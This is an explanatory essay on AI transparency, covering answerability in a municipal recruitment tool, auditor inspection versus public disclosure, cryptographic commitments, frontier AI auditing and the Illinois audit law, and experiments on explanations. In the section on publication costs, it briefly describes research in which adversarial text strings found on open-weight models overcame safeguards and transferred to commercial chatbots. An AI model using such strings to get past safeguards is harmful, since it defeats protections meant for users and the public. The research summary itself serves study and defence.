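*Inquisitive semantics* (Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen, 2013) gives "Will Peter attend the meeting, or Maria?" as an example of overlapping alternatives, when the question is asked in a way that leaves open whether both or neither will come.

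| Who attends | Inside "Peter attends" | Inside "Maria attends" | Inside "neither attends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only Peter | Yes | No | No |
| Only Maria | No | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No | Yes |

Suppose we learn only that Peter is coming. The top two rows remain possible, and both lie inside "Peter attends", so the question is settled. According to the proof, we should then have excluded Maria's alternative, but we haven't, because she may still come too. If we then learn that both are coming, only one row remains, and it lies inside two alternatives. By the paper's condition, the question is no longer fully settled, even though we now know exactly who will attend. Ciardelli and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the information lie inside at least one alternative.

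The condition for partial settling can also be met by information that doesn't help answer the question. Suppose we want to know whether software or a person scores a candidate, and we learn that the tool translates every answer before scoring it. This rules out all the systems without translation, so P shrinks and meets the condition, but we still know nothing about who does the scoring.

Both results are easy to repair, provided that P contains at least one possible system and fits the question's assumptions:

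- The question is partly settled if P has nothing in common with at least one alternative.
- The question is settled if P lies inside at least one alternative, Aᵢ.
- The answer Aᵢ also excludes every other answer if P has nothing in common with any other alternative. If the alternatives never overlap, this follows automatically.

The correction doesn't change the result about CVs, because a path cannot both exist and not exist. It doesn't change the result about automatic scoring either, because both kinds of path remain possible. But answers can overlap in recruitment. For jobs with many applicants, the researchers considered having the tool and the recruiters assess each candidate side by side. If a candidate then asked whether software or a person had assessed her, both answers would be true, but under the paper's condition the question would wrongly count as unsettled.

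### Three ways to use the same tool

For senior positions, candidates send a CV, and a recruiter and the hiring manager each score it on a four-point scale, then meet to agree on a shortlist. The shortlisted candidates complete a personality test and an interview, the recruiter checks their references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice. The researchers examined three ways of adding the tool to this process.

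| Arrangement | What the tool does | Who decides the shortlist | Whom the municipality's staff consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal integration | Takes applications and removes people who do not meet the mandatory requirements | The recruiter and hiring manager, after scoring the candidates themselves | Everyone who meets the requirements |
| Assessment integration | Also interviews, scores and ranks candidates | The recruiter and hiring manager, who start from the tool's ranking | Everyone who meets the requirements |
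| Full integration | Also divides the ranking at a threshold | The tool | Only candidates above the threshold |

When the tool is only minimally integrated into hiring, staff still score CVs. If a candidate asks whether her CV counts, a provider that answers only for its own product would truthfully say no, but this would mislead her because her CV still counts in the hiring process. Andrew Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for this kind of mistake, in which people check one component and assume that the result holds for the whole process.

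With assessment integration, the meeting still takes place, but nobody arrives with an independent opinion of the candidates. Accepting the tool's ranking takes no effort, but overruling it means reading a candidate's detailed results. The tool also has no function for editing scores. The researchers expect this to encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong. Their prediction is reasonable, but they could not observe how recruiters used the tool because the municipality had not yet installed it.

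With full integration, candidates below the threshold are rejected before anyone at the municipality has considered them. *Transparency as Answerability* describes them as rejected by AI alone and never seen by a human assessor. This can't be right for all of them, because the provider's outsourced assessors would have scored a minority. The paper itself draws attention to this hidden human scoring, so the mistake shows how easy it is to overlook.

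### What each person can find out

People in different roles see different parts of the same process, so the formal account describes a role by the questions people in it legitimately need answered, their *structural knowledge* of how the system works, and their *operational access* to actual data and results. The researchers compare structural knowledge to a manual and operational access to live gauges. Someone needs the manual to interpret the gauges, but it doesn't contain the current readings.

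Under the formal definition, a system is transparent to a role only if people in that role can answer all their questions with the knowledge and access they have. The definition is all or nothing, so it doesn't measure the degrees of transparency the paper sets out to describe. For the municipality, the researchers instead judged each question separately. Some of their results are below.

| Question | Before the tool | Minimal | Assessment | Full |
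|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: Was I hired, and where was I eliminated? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate: How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Yes, through someone else | Yes, through someone else | Partly, through someone else | Partly, through someone else |
| Recruiter: Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly above the threshold, no below it |
| Appeals assessor: What was the decision based on? | Yes, through someone else | Yes, through someone else | Partly | Partly |
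| Appeals assessor: Do the records show whether staff followed the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Most answers get worse as the tool takes over more of the work, but those in the last row improve. Before the tool, staff made important decisions in meetings and recorded little beyond rough scores and personal notes, so an appeals assessor could not check whether they had followed the procedure. Software that stores every answer and score leaves a better record.

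A candidate's main problem is that she may not know what to ask. The researchers interviewed two municipal employees who had previously used the tool as candidates elsewhere. They knew that AI would interview and evaluate them, but not that a separate component did each job. The tool gave them the impression that their conversation partner was also judging them. A candidate might therefore ask why the interviewer disliked her tone in the chat, although the component that interviewed her did not evaluate it. Van Fraassen would call the right response a *correction*, which denies something the question takes for granted. The municipality could give this correction to every candidate before the interview.

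An appeals assessor has the opposite problem. The researchers imagine a candidate who gives hostile answers to questions 3 and 4 and scores zero on both, then gives highly competent answers to questions 5 to 20 but scores low on all of them. The assessor can see that the later scores look wrong. If a person scored the interview, the hostile answers may have influenced those scores. The software scores each answer separately, so if it scored the interview, the assessor should suspect a fault instead. The assessor can't tell what to investigate without knowing whether a person or the software did the scoring.

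Seeing part of a process can also mislead people. Suppose a bank shows an applicant six factors that affected her credit score but may also use a fraud check that it does not describe. She cannot conclude that the six factors produced the decision, because the fraud check might have overridden them. The formal account rules out treating visible information as the cause of an outcome whenever an undescribed path might bypass that information.

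The hidden human scoring and the unrecorded meetings explained many of the gaps in the municipality's results. As a result, the provider had to disclose which candidates its human assessors had scored, and the municipality introduced routines for recording informal decisions. In interviews three months after the assessment, staff told Brännström and colleagues that they had used the report in planning and training, although some had found its technical language difficult.

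### Information on both sides of a contract

A candidate who asks whether the municipality treated her fairly needs information from both organisations. The provider knows how the tool produces scores, and the municipality knows what its staff do with them.

The provider had tested its most frequently used scoring models and found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity. This is useful evidence about the models, but it doesn't show whether the human assessors are biased. They read whole interviews and may pick up more clues about a person's background. The tests also don't show whether recruiters treat candidates with equal scores equally.

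To judge how a scoring model affects people, someone must be able to find it in the whole process, follow its output to a decision, and trace its input to its source. The joined maps made this possible for all three arrangements. The person also needs to know who applies, but the maps did not cover this because candidates came through public job advertisements and another company's software. If the advertisements mostly reached one group, even a fair scoring model would not make the hiring process fair.

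The provider described its tool as support for recruiters and emphasised that it made no hiring decisions. Brännström and colleagues argue that the provider still bears some responsibility if decisions rest on the information the tool supplies, and suggest that the provider state more precisely which parts of the decision it is responsible for. With full integration, the provider's description would be hard to defend, because the tool's ranking would determine which candidates recruiters meet.

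The researchers want to base the provider's duties on what the deployer already has to answer for. A municipality has to treat candidates equally and justify its decisions whether or not it uses AI, so its supplier should give it whatever it needs to meet these obligations. This would make the instructions required by Article 13 of the AI Act more specific. A buyer could attach a list of questions to the contract and ask the supplier to show, before delivery, how people in each role would get their answers.

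### Who decides which questions count

The account depends on a list of legitimate questions, which the formalism cannot provide. The researchers derive the questions from people's rights, duties and practical responsibilities. In the municipality, they used the professional responsibilities of the staff they interviewed in place of a full legal analysis, and they call the resulting list illustrative.

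An organisation that writes its own list of questions can make the test very easy. A bank might accept "Did you record my income correctly?" as legitimate but leave out "Why does one missed payment count for so much?" If a role has no questions on its list, any system is transparent to it under the formal definition. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a related objection to van Fraassen in 1987, arguing that without limits on which reasons count as relevant, almost anything could explain almost anything.

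This weakness is less serious if someone else writes the list. A legislator could set minimum questions for each role, and candidates or their unions could propose more. This would improve on a general duty to be transparent because people could see which questions an organisation had left out and argue about each one. But a formal proof that a system answers the listed questions would still not show that they were the right ones.

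### Whether the person understands the answer

The researchers deliberately leave out of the formal account whether anyone understands the answer. They argue that if the system lacks the necessary information, no explanation can be truthful, however well presented. They add that a legitimate question narrows the subject to something the person asking already has reason to care about, which should make the answer easier to follow.

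The argument for checking the system before the presentation is convincing, but answerability alone is a low standard for explanations to ordinary people. A bank could give an applicant its complete formula and all of her data, which would in principle settle what she would have had to change. But the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not an intelligible explanation. The researchers suggest that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act is meaningful for a role when it settles that role's legitimate questions, though they do not offer this as a legal interpretation. A court would probably also ask whether the person could understand the explanation.

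They acknowledge the gap and consider the most important subject for further work to be *effective* transparency, where an answer lets people act or judge as their role requires. For example, a recruiter may know that a score is wrong but have no authority to change it.

### Whether the map is true

An answer based on the map can be wrong if the real process differs from it. Suppose a hiring manager secretly lets his friends through the selection meeting. The map shows that every shortlisted candidate passed the same assessment, so they appear to have been treated equally. The researchers propose that anyone who discovers such a deviation should add it to the map as an alternative path and work out what information the path must have used. This is a sensible way to investigate a known problem, but it can't be applied to deviations nobody has noticed.

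The researchers based their maps of the municipality mainly on interviews, documents and a demonstration of the tool, and checked them with the people they had interviewed. This is a good way to find procedures that staff and their managers describe differently, but it is less likely to reveal something that everyone involved misunderstands or wants to hide. To confirm that CVs don't affect the tool's scores, someone would have to inspect the software or test it with altered files.

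There is also little evidence yet that answerability works elsewhere. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) had already used the same kind of map, based on interviews with two recruiters and a developer, to look for bias in another recruitment process. The mapping method is therefore reusable, but that study did not test which roles could get answers to their questions. Even in the municipality, much of the practical benefit may have come from drawing and discussing the maps, which does not require the formal theory. The researchers disclose that Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, although the firm was not paid for the academic work. An independent team could test the account by mapping the same process separately and comparing its verdicts on each question with the original ones.

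## Inspection by auditors in place of public disclosure

Brännström and colleagues could map the municipality's hiring process because the municipality and its supplier let them question staff and read internal documents. A rejected candidate could not have done this, however much the two organisations published. Some critics of transparency conclude that accountability depends less on what the public can see than on whether someone qualified can get access to an organisation, ask questions and report the answers. These critics would put inspectability first among the nine principles of Transparency by Design.

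### Why seeing inside a system may not be enough

In their 2018 article *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue against relying on visibility, because people can see all of a system and still not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the design but could not say exactly where the fault was. Even the full code, training data and test data would only show a system at one moment, so a supervisor who obtains the bank's credit model in March may be studying one that the bank replaces in April.

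Exposure also achieves little if the people exposed have no reason to fear it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far been powerful enough to resist calls for openness. If misconduct continues after it is exposed, the public may only become more cynical.

An organisation can hide things, accidentally or deliberately, by publishing too much. One that has to share its records might deliberately print them all on hundreds of reams of paper. A bank could do the same by answering a question about refusals with 2,000 pages of test results.

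Ananny and Crawford do not recommend professional auditors as the remedy. They want people to look across a whole system, including its staff, institutions and data, instead of inside one part of it, so their criticism applies to auditors too. An auditor who reads the bank's code but never asks how loan officers use the score could miss as much as the public does.

*Transparent to whom*, another article from 2018, comes closer to arguing for inspection. It concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Most loan applicants lack the time and training to be that audience. Inspectors are obvious candidates, although journalists and campaigners can also do the job if they have access to the information.

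### How explaining themselves can change what experts do

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that public transparency can make experts worse at their work. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that people may "massage the truth" when they know their words will become public. Nguyen thinks experts may change their decisions as well as their stated reasons.

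He argues that public transparency requires experts to justify themselves to people without their training. Such people cannot assess many of the experts' real reasons, either because the evidence takes expertise to evaluate or because the expert relies on trained perception, like a paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention. Experts are therefore pressed to find reasons that outsiders will accept. Under light supervision, they can act as before and invent a reason to report. Under stricter supervision, they avoid any action they cannot justify publicly. In the worst case, they adopt the measure the public uses to judge them as their own goal.

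Nguyen takes his examples from research on institutions. For years, the website Charity Navigator rated charities mainly by how little they spent on administration. To get good ratings, charities cut staff and offices until some could not work effectively. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could appear to be failing. Similarly, if a regulator ranked banks by how few loan applicants they refused, a bank could improve its position by lending to people who were unlikely to repay.

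The philosopher Hanna Metzen gives the best reply in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025). She distinguishes between making information available, explaining it so that a particular audience can understand and assess it, and having to respond to that audience's criticism. Nguyen objects to the demand for explanation. If the bank puts its test results in a public archive, outside statisticians can examine them without anyone at the bank having to invent a simpler reason for a technical choice.

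Metzen thinks that disclosure without explanation can be harmful. A declared conflict of interest can make an honest expert look compromised, because readers cannot tell whether it affected the advice. It can also make a dishonest expert feel freer to give biased advice, since the audience has been warned.

Nguyen himself accepts that transparency is especially justified for COMPAS, the tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Its developers had to decide whether to use data on people's social and economic position. These data make predictions more accurate but are likely to lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Experts in machine learning have no special authority on whether that is fair, or on whether it is fair for a bank to use shopping habits in its credit scores. Nguyen's argument is a good reason not to make engineers defend every technical choice to the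 public, but it doesn't justify withholding information about who is harmed by a model's mistakes.

### What publication can cost

Supporters of inspection also point out that publication can do harm, and the evidence is better for some harms than for others.

The risk to privacy is well established. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) queried the language model GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of passages of its training text, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Publishing the training data itself would be worse, because it would expose all the personal information it contains. The bank could let an auditor study past borrowers' records on its premises, but it could not publish them online.

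There is also good evidence of gaming, at least where people can easily change the information that a rule uses. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, 2011) examines a poverty score that determined who could receive welfare benefits in Colombia. After local officials learned the formula, an unusual number of families began to score just within the limit for benefits. The danger is smaller for rules that people can satisfy only by becoming safer borrowers, and the Colombian case does not show that every published rule will fail.

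The security risk depends on what an organisation publishes. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used models with public weights to find strings of text that overcame safeguards. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights were secret. Publishing the exact patterns that a fraud filter looks for would similarly help criminals, but error rates for different groups of borrowers would be of little use to them.

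The harm to *trade secrets* is the hardest to judge, because the company that claims it usually holds the evidence. Some claims are surely true, since a competitor could save a lot of money by copying a training method. But IBM's near-perfect score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the credit agency's conduct in CK's case are reasons to doubt others.

Confidential inspection reduces all four risks but does not remove them, because each additional person who sees a secret could leak it. It also gives organisations less excuse to refuse all scrutiny. For example, a bank that cannot safely publish its fraud filter can still show it to an inspector.

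### How to prove that a secret rule was followed

A decision-maker can use cryptography to let others check some claims about a decision rule without showing the rule to anyone. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the decision-maker commit to a rule before using it and then prove that each decision followed it.

A *commitment* is the digital equivalent of leaving a document on the table in a sealed envelope. The bank cannot change the document later, and nobody else can read it until the bank opens the envelope. The bank can make a commitment with a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse.

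A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, with a half chance of being right. If he repeated the test 20 times, the chance of guessing correctly every time would be about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red. The bank's proof would use equations instead of balls, and anyone could check it without talking to the bank.

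A bank could combine the two techniques as follows.

1. Before it accepts any applications, the bank fixes its scoring rule *f*, chooses a long random number *r*, and publishes the commitment *c* = H(*f*, *r*), where H is the hash function. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the rule.
2. When a woman applies, the bank commits to her data *x* in the same way, with a new random number *s*, and publishes *d* = H(*x*, *s*). It gives her *x* and *s*, so she can check that the envelope contains her real income and debts.
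3. The bank applies the rule and tells her the decision, *y* = *f*(*x*).
4. The bank produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values of *f*, *r*, *x* and *s* for which all three equations hold.
5. She, or anyone she asks, runs a program that checks the proof against *c*, *d* and *y*.

If she later sues, a court can order the bank to reveal *f* and *r*. The court then recalculates *c*, and if the result matches the published commitment, the court knows the bank used this rule.

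The proof shows that the bank chose its rule before it saw her application and used the same rule for every decision it proved against *c*. Everyone must check against the same public commitment; otherwise the bank could give one commitment to its friends and another to everyone else. Such methods protect what Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*.

The proof does not show that the rule is fair. A rule that refused everyone from one neighbourhood would pass every check if the bank applied it consistently. The proof also does not show that the information is true. A manager who wanted to help a friend could not secretly change the rule, but could enter a false income and then correctly prove that the rule accepted it.

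The same techniques can prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that it never uses an applicant's recorded race. But a postcode can reveal much the same information, so someone still has to decide which facts would make the rule acceptable. Producing a proof also takes far more computing power than making the decision, which is a serious problem for a large language model but only a minor one for a points table. The bank also needs a new commitment every time it retrains its model.

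Because of these limits, the method is more useful with an inspector. An auditor could examine the rule in private, test it for discrimination, and publish an opinion that cites the commitment *c*. Applicants could then verify that the bank was still using the rule the auditor had examined.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI developers

A credit model is small enough for an inspector to test thoroughly. The most capable general-purpose models are much harder to inspect, and some of their risks come from how their developers work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system in which private auditors examine the companies that make these models. They count a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

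According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments currently rely on publicly available information and products. Developers that give more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These developers can substantially influence what assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Readers may not be able to tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld.

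The proposed auditors would be independent organisations, either commercial or non-profit, with expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. An organisation that lacked some of this expertise could hire subcontractors or join a consortium. Auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

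The audit would examine the whole company because a model can cause harm before it is released, for instance if someone steals it or if staff give it too much freedom on internal systems. Auditors would need to study the inside of the model, see how the company trains its models and divides its computing power, read records of its safety decisions, and interview staff. To protect the most sensitive material, a company could show it to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could analyse the material and summarise it for the auditors, who would then have to verify that the summary was reliable.

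Four "AI Assurance Levels" would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended for frontier AI in general |
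| 2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

As the table shows, a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed even at the level of auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the leading developers.

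Audits can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding would therefore state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as safety culture, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly. This is a good answer to Ananny and Crawford's complaint that inspection only captures one moment, but it would require companies to give auditors near-permanent access.

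Several of the proposal's 48 listed contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, such as METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, and could gain work if governments adopted it. The contributors did not all endorse every claim. Their expertise is a reason to take the technical advice seriously, but because some of them could benefit, there is reason to want other people to decide who may audit and what auditors may charge.

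### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require regular independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Much of the rest of the law resembles the California and New York laws, which do not require independent audits.

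Under the Illinois law, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publicly report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit adds someone who can check these documents against what the company does.

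The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published in redacted form. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer can still impose security and confidentiality procedures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the law's detailed requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

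Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden expects it to cover the developer's internal controls and all its obligations under the Act. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, limits it to the section on frameworks, as does Wilson Sonsini. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether a company had reported its safety incidents to the state.

European law relies more on public authorities. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can obtain the documentation and training data, and in some circumstances the source code. But Article 43 lets the supplier of a credit-scoring model assess the model's compliance without an outside auditor before selling it. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act does require yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City requires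 bias audits of some hiring tools.

None of the American laws on frontier developers would require an audit of the loan applicant's bank, because the bank uses AI to make lending decisions but doesn't develop frontier models. She would have to rely on the banking supervisor, an ombudsman or the authorities that enforce discrimination law.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. An auditor who depends on the developer for future fees has a reason to overlook problems, even if nobody asks them to.

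A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

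The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect was due to the method of payment. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgment about a company's safety culture. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the usual appeals to professional integrity. A state could copy its design by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

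Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, companies to accept standard terms so that they cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Digital Services Act makes platforms pay for their own audits but forbids fees that depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the platform, but auditors may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

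### Auditing without agreed criteria

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards. AI auditors have no standards as settled as these, and competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A bank predicts every case perfectly and lends only to those who would repay.

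| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Wrongly refused | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 40% |

An auditor who looks for equal error rates would approve the model, while one who looks for equal refusal rates would find that the bank refuses the second group twice as often. More access would not settle the disagreement, because both auditors already know everything about the model. Someone with the authority to choose the criterion has to decide.

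The Illinois law avoids part of this problem by having auditors check whether a developer complies with the requirements on frameworks. But developers write their own frameworks, so one that makes modest promises may pass more easily than one that makes ambitious promises and misses some of them. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and compare companies with outside standards. This would make weak promises less useful, but it would also give private firms considerable power over what counts as safe.

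### Trusting a report that the public cannot check

Inspection requires the public to trust the inspector instead of the company. Nguyen points out that this only moves the choice between trust and transparency "up a level". Regulators may start to favour the industry they supervise, perhaps because they hope to work in it later. But if the public demands that regulators explain every decision, the regulators face the same pressures as the experts they inspect.

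The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, raises a related objection to technical transparency about the algorithms that governments use. She argues that ordinary people and officials cannot interpret the information, so power passes to unelected AI experts from private companies, who can obscure details as well as reveal them. She wants governments to justify the system as a whole, in language the public can understand and by standards chosen through politics. For a child protection algorithm, the public would debate how the system distributes benefits and burdens among families, and could hold the responsible officials to account.

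Pamuk's objection applies even more strongly to confidential audits, since outsiders have less chance of catching an expert's mistake. The audits can still be useful, because voters can decide how many wrongful investigations of parents they would accept to protect one more child, but they need someone with access to the records to find out how many the system causes.

People routinely trust experts they cannot check. Nguyen discusses Philip Kitcher's suggestion that people can check such experts indirectly, by starting from experts whose success is visible. Anyone can see that a bridge stays up, so they can trust its engineers, and then the materials scientists whom the engineers trust. AI auditing does not yet have a success that is as easy to see. If an audited developer goes five years without a catastrophe, that may be because the audits worked or because the company was lucky.

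Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. They also want funders to pay for public assessments of audit quality. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit reports, and everyone else would receive a summary or redacted version.

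Even a short public version of the audit report could give readers a reason to believe or doubt its conclusion. It could state who chose and paid the auditor, which criteria the auditor applied, and what the auditor asked to see but did not get. A company would rarely need to keep any of this secret, and a journalist could follow it up without understanding how the model works.

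## Whether explanations and AI labels help those who receive them

Most supporters of explanations, model cards and labels assume that people can use what an organisation tells them, while many supporters of inspection doubt it. Researchers have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups different amounts of information about the same system.

More information could help people *understand* the system better (for instance, by being able to predict its output), make better *decisions*, or match their *trust* to the system's reliability. One benefit does not guarantee another. A loan officer could memorize his bank's points table and still approve the wrong people. He could also know that the model is right 80% of the time, and trust it to exactly that degree, without being able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

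### Following advice and judging it

Suppose a model recommends whether to accept or refuse each of 100 loan applicants, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A loan officer can follow or overrule each one.

| | Right advice he follows | Wrong advice he follows | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 points | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 of 80 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 25 points | 76 |
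| Explanation that exposes errors | 60 of 80 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 55 points | 76 |

The officer makes six more correct decisions with either explanation. The persuasive one helps only because he follows the model more often and the model is usually right. He is no better at spotting its mistakes, and he follows two more of them than before. If the model were right only half the time, the persuasive explanation would not improve his decisions.

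Researchers often report *appropriate reliance*, the share of cases in which someone follows right advice or overrules wrong advice. The last column of the table gives this share, which cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart, although the gap can. An officer who followed every recommendation would make 80 correct decisions, more than in any row of the table. Keeping a person in the process is therefore worthwhile only if the gap is large enough or the person contributes something else.

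### Readable models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early test of the readable models that Rudin and others recommend. It describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see how the model calculated the price, and half saw only the result. The models' predictions were almost always identical, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

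In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw how the two-fact model worked were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though the model's estimates were better than their own.

The last apartment was chosen so that the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the price *less* than people who could not. The effect was small. Based on the published test statistic, seeing the calculation accounted for just under 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the model's price. But the second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, produced the same result.

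The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they learned there was a model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people were so busy with the model's details that they overlooked the odd apartment. A bank could use both remedies cheaply by asking loan officers for their own opinion before showing them the score, and by flagging unusual files.

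Given these results, it isn't safe to assume that a readable model improves its users' decisions. The results don't affect the argument that an engineer or auditor, who has days to study a model, can find faults more easily in a readable one.

### A grade with three levels of explanation

Most experiments on explanations study people who use a system's advice. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied people the system had judged, who are more like the loan applicant. Classmates had graded the essays of 103 learners on an online course, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless graders. The learners then rated their trust in the grading from 0 to 6.

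| What the learner received | Average trust when the grade was about as expected | Average trust when it was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusts for bias | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| All of that, plus the original grades and the adjustments | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among learners who received only the grade, a disappointing result lowered trust by more than a point, a large difference (about one standard deviation). The difference disappeared when learners also received an explanation of the procedure, but returned when they were shown the original grades as well. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide some transparency, but not too much.

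That conclusion is tentative, partly because each cell of the table contains only a small number of people. The trust scale also averaged four questions, one of which was how well learners thought they understood the grading, so it mixes trust with perceived understanding, which need to be kept separate.

More importantly, the experiment did not check whether the disappointing grades were fair. If the original grades showed a learner that one careless classmate had pulled her result down, she had good reason to lose trust and the evidence she needed to complain. A bank that chose its explanations by how much trust they produced would tell refused applicants about its careful procedure but not about the entries in their files.

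### What meta-analyses find

Haag (2026) combined the results of studies with 4,589 participants in total in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" means explainable AI). People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people who had no help, but explanations added little to the benefit of the advice alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from adding explanations to AI predictions.

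An average effect near zero can hide large positive and negative effects. At a public art festival, for example, Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues found that explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. Its first experiment shows the prediction and the explanation in separate stages so that the researchers can measure what each contributes. Without this separation, a company could present the benefit of an accurate prediction as evidence that its explanations work.

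### Explanations written by language models

Language models write explanations that readers often find much more pleasant to read than a list of weights. In a 2025 study by David Martens and colleagues, more than 90% of general users found stories written by a language model more convincing than the technical explanations they were based on. For SHAP explanations, the stories also greatly improved people's understanding of how the model being explained reached its decisions. But the stories did not change how often people agreed with those decisions.

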